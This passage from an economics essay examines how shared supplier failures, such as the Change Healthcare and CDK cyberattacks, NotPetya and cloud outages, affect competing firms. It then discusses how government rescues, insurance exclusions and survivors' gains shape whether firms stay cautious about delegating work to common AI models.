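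*Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals' Finances* (American Hospital Association, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% of which reported a financial impact. Of the 82% with cash-flow problems, nearly 60% said the attack affected their revenue by $1 million a day or more. The firm Kodiak Solutions estimated that claims fell $6.3 billion short between 21 February and 9 March, according to HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers. Hospitals could submit many of those claims later, so much of the shortfall was delayed rather than lost. But 27% of respondents to an American Medical Association survey said insurers had rejected claims for arriving too late.

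Using a clearinghouse other than Change Healthcare helped, but few practices avoided the outage's effects entirely. Eliciting Insights and HFMA's *Change Healthcare Impact* (2024) reports a survey of 205 physician group executives about the outage, taken roughly five weeks after it began.

| Effect on the practice | Change was its main clearinghouse | Another company was |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption to more than 20% of daily claims | 87% | 39% |
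| Slight disruption | 11% | 52% |
| No disruption | 1% | 6% |
| Cash-flow problems | 86% | 60% |

Many practices found that they depended on Change indirectly, through other software. Some insurers also had exclusive contracts with Change, which practices could do little about, so a doctor who had carefully chosen another clearinghouse could still have trouble reaching those insurers.

Switching clearinghouses after the attack was hard too. Two-thirds of the hospitals in the American Hospital Association's survey called it difficult or very difficult. In the American Medical Association's survey, a quarter of respondents said that another clearinghouse would cost too much, and 36% mentioned exclusive contracts or systems that didn't work together. One practice that switched had 9,000 claims denied.

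Change's rivals gained business that lasted. Inovalon signed up organisations with about 344,000 doctors, pharmacists and other providers, roughly 4% of the national total, and told Reuters that 98% of them were now on long-term contracts. Waystar added more than 30,000 providers, and most of its clients signed for two or three years. Availity helped over 300,000 providers through a free service but would not say how many became permanent customers. These figures come from companies with an interest in looking successful. Analysts told Reuters that they lacked the data to measure changes in market share, and one consultant thought that providers were more often adding a second clearinghouse than leaving Change completely. But Change does seem to have lost customers, because Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealthcare expects to lose up to 2.8 million members in 2026* reported that UnitedHealth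 was still trying to win them back in early 2026.

UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the attackers got in through a portal without multi-factor authentication, a standard precaution. So a careless supplier did lose customers to competitors. Nobody seems to have measured whether the hospitals and practices that escaped the outage took patients from those that didn't. They probably took few, since patients don't know which clearinghouse their doctor uses and often have to choose a doctor their insurer covers.

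### Advances and loans to healthcare providers

Help came from both the government and UnitedHealth. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, advanced $3.3 billion to 8,538 providers. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS' Change Healthcare hack relief funds overpaid most receiving hospitals* reports that a provider could receive up to 30 days of its average Medicare payments, and that CMS took the money back over the next 90 days without interest. CMS had recovered 96% of it by mid-June 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS to end Change hack funding assistance in July*.

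UnitedHealth lent providers much more, a total of $9.03 billion, of which they had repaid about $5.8 billion by mid-2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Providers repay $5.8B in Change Healthcare cyberattack loans*. UnitedHealth Group announced a charge of about $800 million in its *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results Teleconference Prepared Remarks* (2026) because it did not expect to collect all of the loans and other money customers owed it.

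The government's advances did not reliably go to the hospitals that had lost the most. *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025) describes a University of Minnesota analysis of nearly 4,400 hospitals. Only 11% applied for and received an advance. Recipients' Medicare income had fallen by an average of 66% in the first six weeks, compared with the same weeks a year earlier. But at least 312 hospitals that got no advance had lost more than the typical recipient, and these were more often rural or outside the large hospital groups. About a third of recipients got at least $1 million more than they had lost in Medicare income, while another third got less than they had lost. The researchers did not count UnitedHealth's loans, which may have filled some of the gaps.

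The CMS advances narrowed the gap between prepared and unprepared hospitals, but probably not by much. A hospital with a working backup had less disruption and less reason to apply, while an unprepared one could borrow without interest. If a bank would have charged 8% a year, 90 days of free credit on $3.3 billion was worth about $65 million, spread over thousands of providers. The money mattered far more to a hospital that would otherwise have run out of cash and closed. Probably few managers skimped on a backup because they expected this help, since CMS had offered relief to providers nationwide only once before, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

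### The CDK outage at car dealers

CDK Global sells software that car dealers use for sales, records and scheduling. According to Gately's *CDK Global Cyberattack to Cost Auto Dealers More than $1 Billion* (2024), a ransomware attack that began on 19 June 2024 affected more than 15,000 dealerships across North America. ArentFox Schiff's *CDK Cyberattack Expected to Cost Car Dealers More than $1 billion* reports that about half of the country's dealerships had trouble operating and that most of CDK's systems stayed off until 5 July. Some dealers went back to pen and paper.

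The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that car dealers lost $1.02 billion in three weeks, or about $68,000 per affected dealership. It also estimated that they lost 56,200 new-vehicle sales, as TVB's *Dealerships Lost $1.02b in Business After Cdk Cyberattack* reports. Quartz points out that dealers would recover some of those sales in the following weeks, because some buyers had only postponed their purchases.

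Unlike most of the medical practices, many dealers were unaffected by the CDK failure, but it still disrupted some whose main supplier was another company. Open Road Auto Group's 19 dealerships in New York and New Jersey ran on a system from CDK's rival Reynolds & Reynolds, but they could not deliver new cars because they relied on CDK for other services (Fortune, 2024).

A buyer who found one dealer's computers down could go to another, so dealers the attack didn't affect probably gained some of the lost sales, but not all of them. In response to the attack, J.D. Power and GlobalData forecast that national retail sales in June would be about 5.4% lower than a year earlier. There seem to be no figures on whether the dealers that stayed open kept any of their new customers. Most people buy a car only every few years, so a two-week outage gives few of them a reason to change dealers, and they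 might not remember it when they next need a car.

CDK kept most of its biggest customers. CBT News reports that many dealers hesitated to renew their contracts after the attack and that CDK offered those affected a rebate of one month's fees. Sonic Automotive renewed anyway, and CDK still had contracts with five of the six largest publicly traded dealer groups. One of the five, Asbury, planned to test software from a newer rival, Tekion, and might later switch completely. Contracts and renewals do not show how much CDK's market share changed, particularly among the thousands of smaller dealers. Still, CDK seems to have suffered less than Change did. This may be because a medical practice can send some of its claims through a second clearinghouse, whereas a dealer who leaves CDK has to replace the software that runs most of the business.

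### Shorter failures in cloud computing, aviation and AI

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and databases to other companies. Its most popular region, Northern Virginia, had an outage of about 14 and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the outage disabled the messaging app Signal for hours, along with Amazon's own video and music streaming. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the cause in detail but does not estimate customers' losses.

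The fault arose in a system that updated the network addresses of a database service called DynamoDB. AWS ran three independent copies of the program so that if one broke, the others could carry on. One copy ran slowly and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old sets at the time, deleted that set and left the database with no address. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand. DynamoDB was back within three hours, but services that depended on it took until the afternoon to recover.

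Some customers had paid to keep a copy of their database in another region and could still use it, although the copies were out of sync for a while. But for about an hour and a half, customers anywhere in the world could not log in to Redshift, a data-analysis service, with one common type of account, because the software checked those accounts in Northern Virginia. A company that had moved to another region to avoid such an outage might therefore still have been unable to work.

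InfoQ (2025) describes a debate after the AWS outage about using several regions or leaving the public cloud. Nobody seems to have measured whether AWS lost market share, or whether firms that kept running won lasting business from those that stopped. Someone who couldn't use Signal could switch to another app within a minute, but could return just as easily the next day.

On 28 November 2025, Airbus told airlines to correct about 6,000 A320-family jets before flying them again, because intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. For most planes, mechanics only had to reinstall an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. By 1 December, fewer than 100 planes still needed the work. Airlines that flew only Boeing jets were not exposed. Avianca, a Colombian airline, said the recall affected more than 70% of its fleet and stopped selling tickets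 for travel until 8 December. Several European airlines finished most of the work over the weekend with little disruption. There seems to be no measure of how market shares changed afterwards, but a disruption this short probably changed them very little.

The recall also shows how a regulator can change what competition rewards. Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States ordered the repair for every affected plane. Without that order, a reckless airline could have kept flying and taken passengers from airlines that stopped to make the repair.

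All of Anthropic's customers lost access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. The American government had ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the ban included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company turned the models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

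This case comes closest to rivals sharing an AI model, but it is a weak test of how sharing one would affect them. According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week and had limited Mythos 5 to a small group. Few firms could have come to depend on either model. The order covered only these two models, so customers could use an older one or go to another company. There seem to be no published estimates of how many firms the withdrawal disrupted, what it cost them or how much business, if any, they lost to rivals. The withdrawal does show that firms can suddenly lose access to a model without a technical fault, and that testing the model more thoroughly would not have prevented the loss.

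### What NotPetya cost the customers of its victims

The NotPetya cyberattack provides better evidence, because researchers compared exposed firms with similar unexposed ones. Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a piece of malicious software, on 27 June 2017 to damage Ukrainian organisations. It entered networks through tax software that firms in Ukraine had to use, then spread to multinationals such as the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck.

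Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, studied the companies that bought from NotPetya's victims. They searched company filings and more than 4,500 news articles and found eight listed firms that the attack hit directly. They then found 233 customers of those firms in a database of almost a million supplier relationships. They compared each customer with firms of similar size in the same industry and country that bought from none of the eight. In their illustration, one maker of medical equipment ships with Maersk, while a similar one ships with a company that has no Ukrainian subsidiary. The two firms may be equally careful, so a difference in how they fare is probably due to the attack.

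The customers' annual profits fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison firms, or about a quarter of what a typical firm in the sample earned. A company with $1 billion in assets that normally made $50 million would have made about $37 million. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the customers lost $7.3 billion in total, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight firms reported losing. The larger figure is less certain because it comes from applying the average effect to all the customers.

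Having other suppliers seems to have protected firms. Among customers with no more than four suppliers in the victim's industry, profits fell by 2.9% of assets, while those with five or more had no measurable fall. That supports the idea that a cautious firm gains from paying for a second supplier. However, the industries are broad, so a firm's other suppliers might not have sold what it needed, and firms with many suppliers may differ from the rest in other ways. The estimate for firms with five or more suppliers is also imprecise, and their profits could have fallen by up to about 1.6% of assets.

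Despite their losses, the customers do not seem to have fallen far behind their rivals. They used their cash and borrowed from their banks, which charged them more. Their workforces and investment then grew about as fast as those of similar firms. Crosignani and colleagues did not measure market shares, but a firm losing many customers to its rivals would probably have cut jobs or investment.

The suppliers that NotPetya hit lost customers, though slowly. Within six months, the affected customers had formed 13% to 15% more new relationships with other suppliers in the same industry than comparable firms. In the following year, they also became more likely to end their relationship with the supplier that had failed. Customers with few suppliers accounted for most of both changes. Change Healthcare's customers likewise often added a second clearinghouse before deciding whether to leave.

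It is less clear that these customers moved to more careful suppliers. Microsoft had already released a patch for one of the weaknesses that NotPetya exploited, but the malware could steal passwords from an unpatched computer and use them to get into patched ones. A company could therefore have patched nearly all of its computers and still have had to stop work.

### Exposure and speed of recovery

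Firms hit by the same failure may recover at very different speeds. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Southwest Airlines was largely unaffected. American and United recovered much sooner than Delta, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at about $500 million.

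So even when every firm is exposed, selection can reward those that prepared to recover. A firm can test its backups, train staff to work without the system or sign a contract with a second supplier in advance. After the Change attack, Waystar could connect a new client within 72 hours of signing a contract, but some practices couldn't switch until another software company rewrote its program. A practice that had arranged for that change beforehand could have resumed submitting claims within days.

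In the running example, cautious firms hit by the same failure can still come out ahead in the long run if they recover fast enough to end the year with more than about 81% of their business. The delegating firms end the year with 40%.

The actual differences in these cases seem to have been much smaller. Delta's $500 million loss was less than 1% of its yearly revenue, so a precaution that slowed growth by several percentage points a year would pay off only if it prevented frequent outages of that size. But many ways of recovering faster cost far less. A tested plan for restarting computers may pay for itself even if the firm uses it only once a decade.

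Recovery speed is also an imperfect sign of preparation. The dealer group Group 1 said that the CDK attack significantly affected its American business from 19 to 26 June 2024 (Lubinsky, 2024, *CDK outage looms over Group 1's earnings call; retailer shares used-car update*). AutoNation, another dealer group, still did not have all its services back in mid-July. Group 1 may have been better prepared, or CDK may simply have reconnected it first.

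A firm can also prepare for outages without becoming more careful about what it delegates. A lender could let an AI model decide every loan application unsupervised and keep a second model as a backup. It would recover from an outage within minutes, perhaps faster than a lender whose staff had to take over manually. Customers would see only that it reopened first, so competition could reward it even though nobody was checking its decisions.

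There seems to be no well-documented case yet of rivals suffering large losses at the same time because their AI models made the same mistake. Recovering from such a mistake would probably take longer than from an outage, because the firms would first have to notice it and then find the decisions it had affected. A lender whose model had approved bad loans for a year could replace the model in an afternoon, but it would already have paid out the money.

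## Rescue when many firms fail together

A firm that fails alone usually bears the loss itself. When many firms fail at once, a government may rescue them all, because their customers cannot easily go elsewhere. This is called a *collective rescue*. The *too many to fail* problem is that a government will not let firms fail when enough of them are in trouble together. A collective rescue can protect small firms as well as large ones. Most of the research is about banks. Kress and Turk (2020), in *Too Many to Fail*, argue that groups of small banks have failed together in every American banking crisis because they hold similar loans and raise money in similar ways.

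### Why buyers run short

The number of failures matters because someone has to take over the failed banks' work. According to Acharya and Yorulmazer in *Too many to fail* (2007), when only a few banks fail, healthy banks can buy them, so the government can let the owners bear their losses. When many fail, the healthy banks cannot buy them all, and the government's best choice is to rescue some or all of them.

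Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*, model this for any number of banks. Suppose there are ten banks, and each healthy one has £30 million to spend. A failed bank's loans are worth £100 million to another bank, which knows how to manage them, but only £60 million to an outside investor. These invented numbers give the following results.

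| Failed banks | Cash of the healthy banks | Price of a failed bank | Sold to healthy banks | Sold to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £270 million | £100 million | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | £240 million | £100 million | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | £210 million | £70 million | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | £180 million | £60 million | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | £120 million | £60 million | 2 | 4 |

When one or two banks fail, the healthy banks bid the price of each up to its full value. When three fail, the healthy banks have too little cash to do that, so they buy the failed banks for less than they are worth. When four fail, the healthy banks can afford only three at the price outsiders will pay, so an outsider buys the fourth and £40 million of its value is lost.

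The government can prevent that waste by letting the fourth bank's owners keep running it. It then gives up the £60 million from the sale and has to raise that money elsewhere to pay insured depositors. If raising £60 million in taxes did £12 million of damage to the economy, the rescue would still be cheaper than the sale. With one or two failures there is no waste to prevent, so the government has no reason to pay for a rescue.

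Governments do seem more willing to rescue banks when many are failing together. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a review of 33 banking crises between 1977 and 2002. When a single bank failed, the authorities usually looked for a private solution and let shareholders and managers take the loss. When the whole system was in trouble, they offered loans and guarantees and very rarely liquidated a bank. This pattern fits the theory, but governments that simply feared a panic would have done much the same.

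### Why banks might choose to fail together

In the *Too many to fail* model, two banks choose whether to make similar investments. As Farhi and Tirole (2012) summarize it in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, if one bank fails, the other buys it at a profit, but if both fail, the government rescues both. The banks therefore compare the profit from being the only survivor with the value of a rescue.

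Suppose two banks each have a 10% chance of failing. If only one fails, the survivor makes £20 million from buying it. If both fail, both are rescued, which is worth £50 million to each bank's owners. When the banks lend to different industries and fail independently, each has a 9% chance of being the sole survivor, worth £1.8 million, and a 1% chance of being rescued, worth £0.5 million, for a total of £2.3 million. When they lend to the same industry and always fail together, each has a 10% chance of being rescued, worth £5 million. So they choose the same industry, which raises the chance that both fail from 1% to 10%, even though each bank is as likely to fail as before.

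The government would like to discourage this by promising never to rescue anyone. But once both banks have failed, a rescue does less damage than keeping the promise, and the banks know that in advance. This problem is called *time-inconsistency*, which means that the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out later.

The government could make failing together less attractive by taking most of the owners' shares when it saves a bank. But Acharya and Yorulmazer point out that owners left with only a small stake may run the bank for their private benefit, and the rescued bank could then end up worth less than a liquidated one.

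Acharya and Yorulmazer argue that small banks have a stronger incentive than large ones to imitate one another. A small bank that fails alone is easy to sell, so it can expect help only if other banks fail too. A large bank may get help even if it fails alone, because nobody can afford to buy it.

The same reasoning could apply to a small firm choosing an AI supplier. If the supplier fails, the firm may share in a rescue when everyone else uses that supplier too, but it will get no help when few others are in trouble. Managers who worry about their reputations already have a reason to choose the popular supplier, and the prospect of a rescue would give them another.

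### Help that the government cannot aim

Some kinds of help reach everybody. When a central bank cuts interest rates to save troubled banks, it also makes borrowing cheaper for businesses with poor projects and reduces what savers earn. Farhi and Tirole argue that much of this harm is the same however many banks are in trouble, so a central bank will accept it only if enough banks need saving.

Suppose a rate cut does £300 million of damage and saves £20 million for each troubled bank. The cut is worthwhile only if more than 15 banks are in trouble. A bank can therefore expect a rescue if twenty others take the same risk, but not if only five do. Each bank that takes the risk makes it safer for the others.

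In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks take risk by borrowing short-term without enough cash in reserve, and their expectations about the central bank can be self-fulfilling. If they expect it to be tough, they hold cash and need no help in a crisis, so it can be tough. If they expect it to be soft, they hold none, and in a crisis it has little choice but to help. In the second case, as Farhi and Tirole put it, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles," because a cautious bank has paid for reserves that its rivals did without.

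When banks in the model can also choose when to be at risk, they choose the same times as the other banks, so that they fail together. Standard finance theory predicts the opposite, because investors value a business that does well when everything else does badly.

Direct payments are easier to target than interest rates, but a government may not know which banks need them and would then waste money on some that do not. In the model, the government makes payments only when a crisis affects a large fraction of the banks, and it combines them with lower rates. Breaking up big banks does not help in this model, because the total amount of risk forces the central bank to act.

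A bank's size can still affect how much risk it takes. Dávila and Walther (2017), in *Does Size Matter?*, find that large banks borrow more than small ones even when the government treats both alike. A large bank knows that its borrowing affects the size of the rescue, while a small bank's borrowing hardly does.

### Why the first bank to fail may get no help

These models assume a government can see immediately how many banks are in trouble. But usually one bank fails first, and nobody yet knows whether others will follow. Nosal and Ordoñez (2013), in *Uncertainty as Commitment*, argue that this uncertainty can make banks careful even if they know the government would rescue them all in a general crisis.

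If only one bank is in trouble, a healthy rival can take it over, and a rescue would waste public money. A government that thinks the trouble is probably limited to one bank will wait for more information, and the first bank in trouble fails in the meantime. No bank wants to be first, so each tries to be slightly safer than the others. In the basic version of the model, this competition removes all the excess borrowing, just as a credible promise of no rescues would. If luck also affects which bank fails first, competition removes only some of the excess borrowing.

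The effect is stronger when there are many banks of similar size. If one bank is much larger than the rest, its rivals probably can't buy it, so the government may have to rescue it even if it fails first. The large bank then has little reason to be careful, and the smaller banks need only be slightly safer than it is.

Nosal and Ordoñez cite the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 as an example. American officials let the bank fail partly because they were unsure how widespread the trouble was. But their other example suggests that uncertainty can lead to a rescue. In 1984, regulators with very little data rescued Continental Illinois because they feared its failure might threaten more than 2,000 other banks.

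A faulty software update can disrupt every customer's systems within an hour, so there may be no first victim, and the government soon knows that the problem is shared. Bad decisions by an AI model would probably be discovered more slowly. The first lender to report heavy losses might then get no help, because the government might not yet know that other lenders had the same problem. That risk would give lenders a reason to check their models, but also one more reason to hide a problem until others reported it.

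### New York's banks in 1857

Nineteenth-century courts made a similar distinction between one failure and many. American banks then had to exchange their notes for gold on demand, and a bank that refused had *suspended* payment. In New York, its creditors could ask a judge to appoint a receiver to wind it up.

The Panic of 1857 began in August with the collapse of a prominent New York bank. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Crisis Chronicles* (2015), a huge run on 13 October forced all but one of the city's banks to suspend. The next morning, eight judges of the state's Supreme Court met to agree on a common approach. *Bank of New York National. Banking Ass'n (New York, NY)*, a collection of press reports, reproduces their conclusions from the *New-York Daily Tribune*. The judges concluded that a bank that could clearly pay all its debts was solvent, even if it had temporarily suspended,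 and should not get a receiver if its officers were acting in good faith. They also concluded that suspension, "when it is general", was not enough to prove fraud or injustice.

A few minutes later, John Livingston, who held two $100 notes that the Bank of New York had refused to pay, asked one of the eight judges for a receiver. The judge turned the request down for the time being. Within days, Livingston wrote to a newspaper that the bank's course was the best for the public and that no lawyer should obstruct the banks.

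The rulings did not spare every bank that failed alongside others. The judges still meant to appoint receivers in cases of fraud or bad faith, and a bank had to show that it could eventually pay. In *Ferry v. Bank of Central New-York*, Allen applied the judges' principle to a bank that had stopped paying because of the crisis, although its assets more than covered its debts. But leniency did not always depend on other banks failing too. Allen added that a single merchant who missed a payment because an expected sum had not arrived would not be insolvent either. A general crisis mainly gave a bank a ready explanation for not paying, which a bank that stopped alone had to supply itself.

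The suspensions outraged President James Buchanan. In December 1857, he proposed a law under which any bank that suspended would go into liquidation automatically, a penalty he called "civil death". This would have solved what is now called time-inconsistency, because nobody would have had the power to relent. It would also have closed nearly every bank in New York that autumn. Liberty Street Economics notes that few banks failed, and the city's banks were paying out gold again by mid-December.

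### Evidence from 21 countries

In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç (2011) tested whether governments are slower to act against a failing bank when other banks are weak. They followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. Of the 164 private banks, governments took over 34 and closed 6, and other firms bought 32.

The purchases complicate the test, because nobody can know whether a bank that another firm bought would otherwise have failed. Brown and Dinç therefore used a *competing-risk hazard model*. A hazard is the rate at which something happens to those it has not yet happened to. The model estimates one hazard for government action and another for purchase:

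hazard of exit *j* = *b*ⱼ(*t*) × exp(*β*ⱼ*X* + *μ*ⱼ)

Here *j* is the type of exit and *b*ⱼ(*t*) is a baseline that changes over time. *X* contains the bank's own size and financial health and the health of other banks in the country, and *β*ⱼ measures their effects. The term *μ*ⱼ stands for unobserved factors and allows the two types of exit to be related, since a bank that attracts buyers may be more or less likely to attract the government's attention.

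The main measure of other banks' health was their capital, the owners' money, as a share of their assets. Moving from a country at the 25th percentile for the health of other banks to one at the 75th raised the rate of takeover or closure by about 15% to 40%. A failing bank with a 10% chance of government action in a year when its peers were weak would have a chance of roughly 11.5% to 14% when they were strong. Weak peers therefore made government action less likely but far from ruled it out.

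Brown and Dinç found fewer government takeovers and closures of banks when other banks were weak. A weak economy does not explain this, because it should make failures more common at such times. The effect remained after they accounted for growth, inflation, banking crises, International Monetary Fund loans and the special treatment of each country's biggest banks. They also considered whether governments held back for fear of bringing down other banks that had lent to the failing one, or of alarming depositors elsewhere. They found no evidence for either, although their yearly data could easily miss overnight loans between banks.

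The effect was weaker in countries where the government had a budget surplus or a small deficit, which suggests that some governments delayed partly because they could not afford to clean up the banks. The effect was stronger for banks that were themselves weak.

The study measured delay but could not measure quieter forms of help, such as emergency loans, because governments often keep those secret. It also does not show whether banks took more risks because they expected leniency. Some governments acted even though failures were widespread. Six of Russia's eight large private banks failed in those years, and the government closed four of them outright. Almost 500 American banks, most of them small, failed between 2008 and 2013, although the government also put public money into hundreds of others.

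### How big a rescue cancels caution's advantage

In the running example, cautious firms come out ahead in the long run if a shared failure that spares them cuts delegating firms to 40% of their business about once every twenty years. Now suppose a rescue leaves the delegating firms with a larger fraction, *k*. With ordinary growth of 10% and 6%, the two kinds of firm grow equally fast in the long run if

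1.10^0.95 × *k*^0.05 = 1.06

which gives *k* ≈ 0.52. The failure costs a delegating firm 60% of its business, and the rescue has to restore only 12 percentage points of that, or about a fifth of the loss. With a slightly more generous rescue, the delegating firms win.

Suppose each rescue restores a third of the business that the delegating firms lost in the failure, leaving them with 60% of what they had before it. If cautious firms start with half the market and a failure happens exactly every twenty years, they have 34% of the market after a century, compared with 79.5% without rescues.

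Even an uncertain rescue can remove the cautious firms' advantage. They would again lose it if the government rescued the delegating firms in only two failures out of five, but left them with 80% of their business each time.

The threshold depends on how often failures happen. If they happened every ten years instead of every twenty, a rescue would have to cover about 60% of the loss to cancel the advantage of caution, compared with about 6% if they happened every 25 years. Rescues therefore undermine caution most easily when its advantage is already small.

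If cautious firms received the same payment as delegating ones, the payment would have to equal about 25% of a firm's business, instead of 12%, before the two kinds grew equally fast. Help that a government cannot target may therefore weaken selection for caution less than help that goes only to the firms that stopped, even though it costs more.

### From banks to technology failures

A rescue can weaken caution in two ways. If managers foresee it, they take more risks. Even if they don't, it keeps careless firms in business, which leaves fewer customers for careful ones. The theories about banks depend on the first effect, but the running example depends only on the second. This difference matters for technology because few managers have seen a collective rescue after an outage, and probably few plan on one.

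Some of the reasoning about banks applies well to technology failures. When many banks fail at once, the healthy ones run out of cash to buy them. When a technology failure hits many firms, the unaffected ones can run out of staff or equipment to serve the other firms' customers. If one hospital in a city cannot treat patients, the others can take them, but if most of the hospitals stop, the government has to get those same hospitals working again, whether or not they were careful.

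However, a government needs days or weeks to organise loans, and most outages are over by then. Loans also cannot restart a supplier's software, but they can keep its customers in business until the software is running again. Healthcare providers received advances and loans after the attack on Change Healthcare, but that outage lasted for weeks and interrupted their income. Even a loan that covers little of a firm's loss can affect selection if the firm would otherwise have closed for lack of cash.

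Governments did not rescue the car dealers that relied on CDK, the airlines that halted flights after the faulty CrowdStrike update, or the firms that bought from NotPetya's victims.

A government may also help a single firm if it is important enough. In September 2025, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover after a cyberattack stopped its factories for weeks and left its suppliers short of money. The retailer Marks & Spencer, which lost online sales for weeks after an attack that spring, got no such guarantee. The government's decision seems to have depended more on how many firms relied on Jaguar Land Rover than on how many firms had been attacked.

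Governments may respond to shared technology failures with leniency more readily than with money, because leniency is quick and costs them nothing at the time. California's regulators could suspend the robotaxi company Cruise because its passengers had other ways to travel. If twenty lenders used the same faulty model, a regulator could hardly suspend them all without cutting off credit to the public. It would more likely give them time to fix the problem, and the careless lenders would keep their licences and most of their customers.

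### Why insurers avoid losses that arrive together

Private insurance could partly replace a rescue, and it could reward caution by charging careful firms less. But insurers rely on their customers not all suffering losses in the same year.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 5% chance a year of losing £10 million. It expects to pay £50 million a year, or £500,000 per firm. If the losses are independent, payouts will exceed £120 million only about once in 700 years. If the losses all come from one shared failure, the insurer pays nothing in most years and £1 billion about one year in twenty. The average cost is the same, but the insurer must have £1 billion available. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium is about £1 million per firm, compared with £560,000 when the losses are independent.

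An insurer doesn't become safer by taking on more customers who use the same supplier, because its possible loss grows as fast as its premiums. Insurers can pass some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure them against many kinds of disaster, including hurricanes. But a hurricane hits one region, whereas a fault in a popular AI model could affect customers all over the world on the same day.

Insurers have responded by limiting what they cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities. It also reported that Chubb would cover some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents, such as a fault in one model that harmed many clients at once, and that QBE had capped its cover for fines under the European Union's AI Act at 2.5% of a policy's total limit. Verisk, which writes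 standard wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026. Insurers may choose not to use the exclusions they are permitted, so these steps do not show how many firms have lost cover.

Insurers had already set similar limits on coverage for cyberattacks. Since March 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair another state's ability to function. Such attacks are among the most likely to hit many customers at once.

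These insurance exclusions can strengthen selection for caution. A delegating firm with full insurance at a flat price would lose little in a shared failure, so a cautious rival would gain little from avoiding it. Without insurance, the delegating firm bears the loss itself, unless the government steps in. But the exclusions also leave many firms uninsured at once, which makes it harder for the government to refuse a rescue.

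One answer is for the government to agree in advance to cover the largest losses. The United States has done this for terrorism since 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led insurers to withdraw cover. In 2022, the US Treasury asked for views on whether catastrophic cyberattacks needed a federal insurance scheme too. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory scheme in which the government would cover AI developers against catastrophic losses and charge each a fee based on its risk, estimated by surveys of experts.

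A public backstop with a flat fee would act like a guaranteed rescue for all firms that use AI. A fee that depended on precautions could reward cautious firms in quiet years, when they most need it. In the running example, the fee would have to reduce delegating firms' annual growth by about four percentage points more than cautious firms' to remove the delegating firms' advantage in an ordinary year. The scheme would also need inspectors who could tell working fallbacks from those that exist only on paper.

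## What prudent firms gain when their rivals fail

Rescuing careless firms takes away gains that careful ones could have made from their failure. When a competitor closes, surviving firms can win its customers, charge more while they face less competition, or buy its business cheaply. These gains grow with the number of failures, so a manager who expects competitors to fail together has an extra reason to avoid failing with them.

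### The last bank standing

*Last bank standing* (Perotti and Suarez, 2002) models banks that can lend prudently or speculatively. Speculative lending earns more now but may bankrupt the bank, which then loses its *charter value*, the profits it could expect from staying in business. If a solvent bank takes over a failed one, the survivor faces less competition and earns more. So a bank that expects its rivals to gamble has more to gain from outliving them.

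In a simplified example, two banks each choose between speculative and prudent lending. Speculative lending brings in an extra £12 million now but has a 20% chance of bankrupting the bank, while prudent lending is safe. A surviving bank's future profits are worth £50 million if it has a competitor and £120 million if it doesn't. If the other bank speculates, the expected value of each choice is as follows.

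| What happens after one bank fails | Lend prudently | Speculate, with independent failures | Speculate, with shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The survivor takes it over | £64 million | £63.2 million | £52 million |
| A new competitor replaces it | £50 million | £52 million | £52 million |

When the survivor can take over the failed bank, prudence is only slightly better than speculation if failures are independent, but £12 million better if they are shared. A bank that always fails along with its rival can never take over the rival's customers. This advantage is separate from the one that comes from compounding, because it would exist even if the failure happened only once.

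The survivor's advantage disappears if the regulator immediately licenses a new competitor, because the survivor then earns no more than before and speculation is more profitable. Prudence is also less profitable if the other bank is prudent, because that bank will never fail and leave the market to its rival. Speculating is then worth £52 million, against £50 million for lending prudently, so one bank speculates and the other lends prudently.

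Economists call such decisions *strategic substitutes* because each bank has less reason to do something when the other does it. The prospect of surviving a rival's failure can keep some firms cautious in a market where most are careless, but in this example it can't make all of them careful. In Farhi and Tirole's model of interest-rate rescues, by contrast, each bank that takes more risk makes risk-taking safer for the rest.

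In an earlier version of the paper, *Last bank standing* (2001), Perotti and Suarez found that existing market concentration does not reduce speculative lending and may increase it. A temporary rise in concentration after a bank fails is much better at discouraging such lending, because only banks that stay solvent benefit from it. The regulator can license new competitors later, so that customers do not pay for the survivors' reward indefinitely.

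Customers may still pay a lot in the meantime. Mayordomo, Pavanini and Tarantino (2020), in *The Impact of Alternative Forms of Bank Consolidation on Credit Supply*, studied the restructuring of Spain's savings banks between 2009 and 2011, when some banks merged and others joined looser business groups. Market power from the mergers led to less lending and higher interest rates than in the business groups, but also fewer bad loans.

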